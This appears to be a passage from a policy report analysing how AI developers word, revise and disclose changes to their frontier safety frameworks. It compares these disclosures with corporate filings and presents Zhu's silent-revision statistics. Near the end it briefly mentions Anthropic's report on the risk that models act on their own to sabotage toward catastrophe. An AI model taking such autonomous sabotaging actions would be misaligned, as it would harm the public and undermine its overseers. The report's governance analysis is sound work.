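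Before such guidance exists, companies' disclosures tend to be generic, as those about AI show. Strauss and colleagues cite an analysis in which 56 percent of Fortune 500 companies listed AI as a risk factor in their 2024 annual reports. They also cite an academic study that found only superficial boilerplate about AI from companies including Netflix, Motorola and Salesforce. SEC staff repeatedly wrote to companies to ask for more detail.

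Companies were no more candid in event reports. Strauss and colleagues collected 7,856 8-K filings about AI from November 2022 to September 2025 and found that they almost exclusively concerned commercial ventures, such as licensing deals and contracts for computing power. Jia, summarising the same research, says roughly two-thirds were positive, while model failures and changes to safety guardrails rarely appeared. Many companies may have had no serious failure to report. But Form 8-K has no item for AI incidents, so managers can also decide that a failure doesn't fall under any existing item.

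The SEC has tried before to make filings easier to read. According to Dyer and colleagues, readability improved between 1998 and 2000, probably because of new plain-English requirements, then declined for twelve years. In 2013 the SEC began a review to find excessive and redundant disclosure. More recently, its chair, Paul Atkins, has argued that companies should disclose only what a reasonable investor would care about. In 2025 President Trump proposed replacing quarterly reports with half-yearly ones.

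Half-yearly reporting would reduce the amount of text, though most of it would remain. In the *Lazy Prices* sample, the average annual report had 44,430 words and the average quarterly report 15,724. Companies file three quarterly reports a year, so moving to a single half-yearly one of the same length would change the total as follows:

Quarterly: 44,430 + (3 × 15,724) = 91,602 words a year

Half-yearly: 44,430 + 15,724 = 60,154 words a year

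That is a cut of about a third, but investors would also wait longer for news, and the change would not make the remaining text more specific.

Pressure to add disclosures continues. In December 2025 the SEC's Investor Advisory Committee recommended guidance for companies to define what they mean by AI, describe how their boards oversee it and report its material effects on their business. Jia notes that the committee wanted this information in existing parts of the annual report rather than a separate AI chapter. Companies might still repeat themselves. Dyer and colleagues found that companies spread their text on fair value, internal controls and risk factors across five major sections of the report.

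## Boilerplate, rewording and length in frontier safety frameworks

Anthropic and OpenAI each have two frontier safety frameworks, one written to comply with the law and one that remains voluntary, whereas a listed company revises a single annual report each year. If legal liability makes developers cautious, the framework written for the law should be worded more cautiously than the voluntary one where both cover the same subject.

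### The same commitment in two documents

Anthropic's *Sharing our compliance framework for California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act* (2025) introduced the Frontier Compliance Framework as the company's response to SB 53 and similar laws. The Responsible Scaling Policy would stay voluntary and set out what Anthropic thinks best practice should be, even where that differs from the legal requirements.

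In both documents, Anthropic commits to a deadline for publishing revisions. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), it promises to publish any new version on or before the day it takes effect, and to record the differences. The compliance framework allows 30 days after a material update, and Anthropic promises there to justify the changes. Anthropic could therefore work under a changed compliance framework for a month before any outsider saw it. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026), a study of how developers revise their frameworks, observes that the compliance framework's clause follows the statute almost word for word.

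OpenAI's compliance framework, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, defines its highest cyber tier, for models that are extremely good at hacking, in much the same terms as the "Critical" category of the voluntary Preparedness Framework. At that level, the Preparedness Framework requires OpenAI to halt further development until it has specified strong enough safeguards, but the compliance framework has no such rule. Forlini reported that each tier came with its own safeguards, but the document lists none. OpenAI promises "appropriate" safeguards there, and promises not to deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds an acceptable level, but gives no figure for that level. It also promises to use the tiers only "where appropriate and practicable", which gives it some answer to the complaint about missing risk tiers.

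The voluntary Preparedness Framework is not very concrete either. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Treatment* (2025), the framework gives only illustrative examples of safeguards, though it also describes how to assess whether they work.

Critics say the binding text is thinner, and both comparisons support them. Gallagher thinks an auditor would probably find that Anthropic had followed its compliance framework, because the company designed it to be easy to comply with. But the binding documents cover more kinds of danger. Anthropic's compliance framework lists cyberattacks and harmful manipulation among its subjects, while its voluntary policy has no thresholds for either. OpenAI's compliance framework covers loss of control, although the company calls most of its tiers for that danger exploratory.

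The companies explain the split mainly by differences in scope. SB 53 defines a catastrophe by numbers of casualties or dollars of damage, while Anthropic's voluntary policy is about the very worst outcomes, such as existential threats. Anthropic also wants to keep that policy focused rather than expand it to meet every legal duty. OpenAI says its voluntary framework goes beyond current law in places and does not depend on legal computing thresholds. These are sensible reasons to have two documents, but unlike fear of liability, they would not explain why OpenAI promises less in its binding document when a model reaches the same level of danger.

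Parts of the compliance documents are boilerplate. For example, OpenAI's description of its security could also describe a bank's: "Access is tightly managed, environments are continuously monitored, and independent assessments validate effectiveness."

Some of the common wording probably comes from regulators. METR (2025) released a template framework that anyone may copy. It draws mainly on the EU code and partly on METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison of what developers had already published. The template has a section called "Risk acceptance determination", and OpenAI has one called "Systemic risk acceptance determination". Shared headings help readers compare developers and are a problem only when the text beneath them is interchangeable too.

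### Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy

In December 2025 Anthropic praised SB 53 for ensuring that safety commitments "can't be abandoned quietly later". Two months later, in version 3.0 of its voluntary policy, it dropped its commitment to pause. SB 53 did not prevent this, but Anthropic did it openly, publishing a long explanation (Anthropic, 2026).

Anthropic thinks the old policy did some good. It pushed the company to build better filters against requests for help with chemical and biological weapons, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar frameworks within months. But the capability thresholds were much more ambiguous than Anthropic had expected. Its models now pass most of the quick biology tests, so it can no longer argue that the risk is low, but passing them does not show that the risk is high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, and the results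 were still ambiguous. Such studies also take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish.

Anthropic had also hoped that governments would respond as the dangers became clearer, but American politics had moved towards competition and growth. Some of the safeguards it might eventually need are more than any one company can put in place. Anthropic cites a report by the research organisation RAND, which found that the security needed to stop the most capable states from stealing a model's weights is "currently not possible".

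The last reason is the strongest, because a promise that nobody can keep has little value. But it concerns future models, so it does not explain why Anthropic also removed its promise to pause training if the security standard it activated in May 2025 was not in place. Anthropic had already shown that it could meet that standard. The argument from ambiguity is weaker, because a company can apply stronger protections even when a result is unclear, as Anthropic did when it released Claude Opus 4.

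Version 3.0 of Anthropic's framework separates what the company will do regardless of what its rivals do from what it recommends for the whole industry. For future models, it mostly replaces lists of required controls with a recommendation that developers make a "strong argument" that they have contained the risk. Anthropic had come to think the lists were too rigid.

Anthropic still promises to delay models that could automate AI research, but only in two situations. Either it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, or strong evidence that every competitor with one can make a strong safety argument. In the second case, it promises to match their precautions and to delay until it does. Anthropic decides whether the evidence is good enough, and admits it will often not know.

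Anthropic now promises less about its future conduct but gives readers more information about current risks. Every three to six months it publishes a Risk Report with test results, current safeguards and an overall judgement of the danger. It also publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of goals that it grades itself on but does not commit to meeting. This change is reasonable for readers who never believed the old promise, but bad for anyone who was relying on it to stop a dangerous training run.

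*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an assessment by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, concludes that honesty about constraints is better than a commitment Anthropic would not follow. But GovAI worries that other developers will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

### What the frameworks leave out

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored twelve frameworks in late 2025, before Anthropic's rewrite. Researchers at SaferAI, an AI risk management organisation, judged each one against 65 weighted criteria and gave a quotation and a reason for every score. They based the criteria on practice in industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance. Some criteria cover whether a company has stated how much risk it will accept, as a probability and a severity. Others cover which measurement would trigger a safeguard, which would show that the safeguard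 was working, and who in the company can challenge a decision.

Anthropic scored highest at 34 percent, Cohere scored lowest at 8 percent, and the median was 18 percent. The researchers also calculated a "peer ceiling", the score a company would get if it matched the best developer on every criterion. For example, if there were two equally weighted criteria, and one company scored 80 and 0 while another scored 0 and 60, their averages would be 40 and 30, but the peer ceiling would be 70.

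| Part of risk management | Median score | Peer ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |
| Treating risks with safeguards | 21% | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | 75% |
| Overall | 18% | 54% |

Every company scored below 25 percent on defining how much risk it would tolerate, and most scored near zero on looking for unidentified dangers. Seven of the twelve scored zero on internal audit. The study also found phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate" attached to the most important decisions, including whether to pause.

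The criteria measure whether a framework contains a commitment, not whether the commitment is good or the company keeps it. A developer with an excellent audit team that its framework never mentions would score zero on audit, and could raise its score by adding a paragraph. SaferAI's researchers helped write the standard behind the criteria, so a low score partly reflects their view of what a framework should contain. They accept that low scores may be natural in a young field. The peer ceiling is harder to dismiss, because a developer can hardly say that a commitment is impossible to write down when a competitor has already written it.

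### How Zhu measured silent changes

A score describes a framework on a single day. Investors missed the new wording in Baxter's annual report because nobody pointed it out, and Zhu tested whether AI developers point out changes to their frameworks. The study's main measure is the silent revision rate, the share of material changes to a framework that the developer does not identify in its account of the revision.

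Zhu collected every public version of the frameworks of twelve developers, along with their changelogs, announcements and marked-up copies. Seven developers had published at least two versions, which gave 19 pairs of consecutive versions. Zhu compared 12 of these pairs one commitment at a time. For eight of the 12, the developer had published some account of its changes. The other four were all xAI's, and Zhu found no such account for any of them.

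A commitment here is any statement of what the developer does, will do or may do. Zhu matched each commitment in the older version with its counterpart in the newer one and recorded whether it had stayed the same, become stronger or weaker, moved to another document or disappeared. Zhu also listed new commitments, for a total of 710 entries. Zhu counted a change as material if it altered a commitment's scope, its trigger, who had to act, how firm the duty was, what the developer would disclose, or what would follow from a result.

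Zhu then asked whether someone who read only the developer's account would learn that a commitment had changed and in which direction. Meta announced one change clearly, stating that its measure for high-risk models had gone from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations". Microsoft announced one change partly, mentioning "adjusting the update cadence" of its framework but not that it would now discuss improvements at least once a year instead of every six months. OpenAI did not announce one of its changes. In the first version of its Preparedness Framework, it promised to "continue to enable external research and government access". The second version has only a discretionary clause on outside evaluation, and none of the twelve items in OpenAI's changelog mentions the difference.

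That OpenAI revision contained 42 material changes. OpenAI announced 18, partly announced 14 and left 10 silent. The strict rate counts a partial announcement as silence, and the lenient rate does not:

Strict: (14 + 10) / 42 = 24/42 ≈ 0.57

Lenient: 10/42 ≈ 0.24

| Revision | Material changes | Announced | Partly announced | Silent | Strict rate | Lenient rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic 1.0 to 2.0 | 79 | 35 | 32 | 12 | 0.56 | 0.15 |
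| Anthropic 2.2 to 3.0 | 86 | 28 | 31 | 27 | 0.67 | 0.31 |
| OpenAI beta to 2 | 42 | 18 | 14 | 10 | 0.57 | 0.24 |
| Google DeepMind 2.0 to 3.0 | 32 | 8 | 11 | 13 | 0.75 | 0.41 |
| Google DeepMind 3.0 to 3.1 | 27 | 14 | 10 | 3 | 0.48 | 0.11 |
| Meta 1.1 to 2 | 81 | 27 | 20 | 34 | 0.67 | 0.42 |
| Microsoft 1 to 2026 | 21 | 3 | 5 | 13 | 0.86 | 0.62 |
| Naver 2024 to 2.0 | 24 | 7 | 11 | 6 | 0.71 | 0.25 |
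| All eight | 392 | 140 | 134 | 118 | 0.64 | 0.30 |

The rates depend on how finely Zhu divides the text. They fell to 0.49 and 0.20 when Zhu counted whole sections instead of single commitments, because one clear mention was enough for a whole section to count as announced.

Longer explanations were not reliably clearer. Anthropic used 14,274 words to explain version 3.0 and clearly announced a third of the changes. Google DeepMind used 358 words to explain version 3.1 and clearly announced just over half.

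The clearest format is a redline, a copy of the document with every edit marked. Anthropic published redlines for five of its eight revisions, but not for version 3.0, which had the most material changes of any revision Zhu traced. One of the silent changes in that version concerned security audits. Under the old policy, Anthropic expected independent validation of its risk assessments, an audit of a sample of its security controls, and tests by renowned outside experts. Zhu found a less detailed version of this commitment in the compliance framework, which is enforceable, whereas the old policy was voluntary. The framework says that controls are "regularly tested and independently reviewed" and names methods such as penetration testing and outside risk assessments, but it doesn't mention the sample audit or the renowned experts.

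### Which changes stayed silent

Across all twelve pairs, 75 percent of the changes to existing commitments (230 of 306) weakened, removed or relocated them. That figure leaves out 173 new commitments, and counting all of them as strengthenings would reduce the share to about 48 percent. Zhu also counted a change as a weakening if it made a commitment stronger in one way and weaker in another, but leaving out these mixed cases lowers the 75 percent only to 70. Developers have clearly loosened many of their existing commitments, but the evidence does not show that their frameworks as a whole commit them to less than before.

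On the strict reading, 70 percent of weakenings were silent, compared with 52 percent of strengthenings. On the lenient reading, the rates were almost the same, at 33 and 30 percent. Developers were therefore about as likely to mention a weakening as a strengthening, but more likely to describe it vaguely. For example, when Google DeepMind dropped the figure "2x" from its definition of dangerously fast AI research, it announced that it had "sharpened" its definitions.

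The strict rate of silence did not fall after SB 53 took effect in January 2026. It was 60 percent for the three revisions before that date and 67 percent for the five after it. These figures suggest that a duty to justify changes has not been enough to make the changes clear. They do not show that the law made revisions less clear, because only Anthropic and Google DeepMind appear in both groups and the later group includes voluntary documents such as Anthropic's version 3.0.

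The study's most serious weakness is that no second human coded the data. A Claude model helped with the first pass, Zhu settled the disputed entries, and other Claude models checked the coding. Two of those checking models agreed with Zhu at more than 0.9 on whether a change was material and on its direction, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. They agreed at only about 0.6 on whether the developer had announced the change, which is below the usual minimum for even tentative conclusions.

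Most of that disagreement was over the line between announced and partly announced, and in the sample the models checked, their strict rates were only a few points below Zhu's. The lenient rate is less certain, because it fell from 53 to 30 percent when Zhu re-examined the disputed entries, while the strict rate fell only from 67 to 64. The finding that developers fail to announce most changes clearly is fairly secure, but the share they never mention at all could easily be different. Nobody has measured the same thing in another industry, so it is unclear whether AI developers are unusual. The study also cannot show that any developer meant to hide a change.

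### A duty to list every change

Zhu proposes requiring developers to list each material change to a commitment and state whether it strengthens or weakens the commitment, in a form that readers can check against the text. SB 53 requires only a justification for changing a framework. The EU code also calls for a description of how the framework changed, but a developer can satisfy that with a general statement, such as that requirements are now less prescriptive.

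The list would not be long. At 30 words per change, OpenAI's 42 changes would take 1,260 words, compared with 1,971 in the account it published. Anthropic's 86 changes in version 3.0 would take 2,580 words, less than a fifth of what it wrote. Anthropic already keeps such a list for its Frontier Safety Roadmap, which even includes the correction of a deadline mistyped as 15 September instead of 30 September.

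A harder problem is who decides which changes are material. Anthropic described the changes in version 3.1 of its policy as mostly clarifications, while Zhu counted four weakenings and one addition. Developers will also be reluctant to list their own edits as weakenings when a prosecutor might quote the list. A redline marks every edit, so nobody has to argue over what to include, but it does not show which edits matter or whether they strengthen or weaken the policy. Requiring both a redline and a list would be best, because readers could use the redline to check the list.

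Readers also need a framework's old versions to check what changed. Anthropic's compliance framework has an itemised changelog, but Zhu could not find the three earlier versions on the site that hosts it, so readers could not check the changelog against them. In 2025 Meta narrowed the scope of its framework without giving the new file a new version number. Requiring developers to keep an archive of numbered versions would add almost no work for them.

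These measures would let watchdogs and legislators find out on the day a developer weakened its framework, though they wouldn't prevent the change. The European AI Office could start now, because it already receives every update from the companies that signed the code.

### How much there is to read

Most of the frameworks themselves are short. The other documents are often longer.

| Document | Length |
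|---|---|
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, version 3.4 | 21 pages, about 8,000 words |
| Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework, version 2 | 17 pages or more |
| OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework | 20 pages, about 4,000 words |
| Microsoft's framework, February 2026 | 16 pages or more |
| Meta's framework, version 2 | 44 pages or more |
| OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.3-Codex | 29 pages or more |
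| Anthropic's 2025 report on sabotage risk | 69 pages or more |

The last of these covers only one danger, that Anthropic's models could take actions on their own that contribute to a later catastrophe. Anthropic (2025) argues that this is unlikely.

Someone who wants to know how Anthropic manages catastrophic risk now has to read the voluntary policy, the compliance framework, the roadmap, the latest Risk Report and a system card for each new family of models. Some Risk Reports also come with an outside review. Anthropic must also send confidential reports to California and the EU. The law requires only some of these documents. Anthropic chose to publish the voluntary policy, the roadmap and the Risk Reports, so cutting the legal requirements would shorten the reading list less than one might expect.

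Specialists can still manage it. Suppose a researcher follows five developers, and each year every one of them publishes two frameworks of 20 pages, four system cards of 100 pages and three risk reports of 70 pages. At two minutes a page:

5 × (40 + 400 + 210) = 3,250 pages

3,250 × 2 minutes ≈ 108 hours a year

That is about 14 working days, which is reasonable for someone whose job is to read these documents but too much for a legislator's assistant or a reporter who covers the whole technology industry. The frameworks account for only 6 percent of the pages, so shortening them would hardly reduce the reading time.

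Length causes more trouble when it separates a claim from its qualification. OpenAI said in the introduction to the GPT-5.3-Codex system card that it was activating safeguards for the model. According to Gallagher, the company acknowledged on page 29 that its measures might not appear to meet the standard in its own framework. A specialist found the passage, but a reader who stopped at the introduction would have got the wrong impression. Developers could fix this by putting every departure from their framework on the first page.

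Vagueness is a bigger problem for specialists than length, because reading more does not resolve it. A researcher can read OpenAI's compliance framework in about 15 minutes and still not know which safeguards a Tier 3 model would get.

xAI's framework shows how little space a definite commitment needs. The MASK rule that watchdogs caught it breaking took only 21 words. In June 2026, Zhu found, xAI replaced that rule with a general statement that it applies "systemic risk acceptance criteria" to each risk, with a margin of security. The phrase resembles the headings in METR's template, so xAI may simply have been adapting its text to European rules, or it may have wanted a rule that was harder to break. The new sentence is longer than the old one, and no outsider could show that xAI had broken it by pointing to a single test score.
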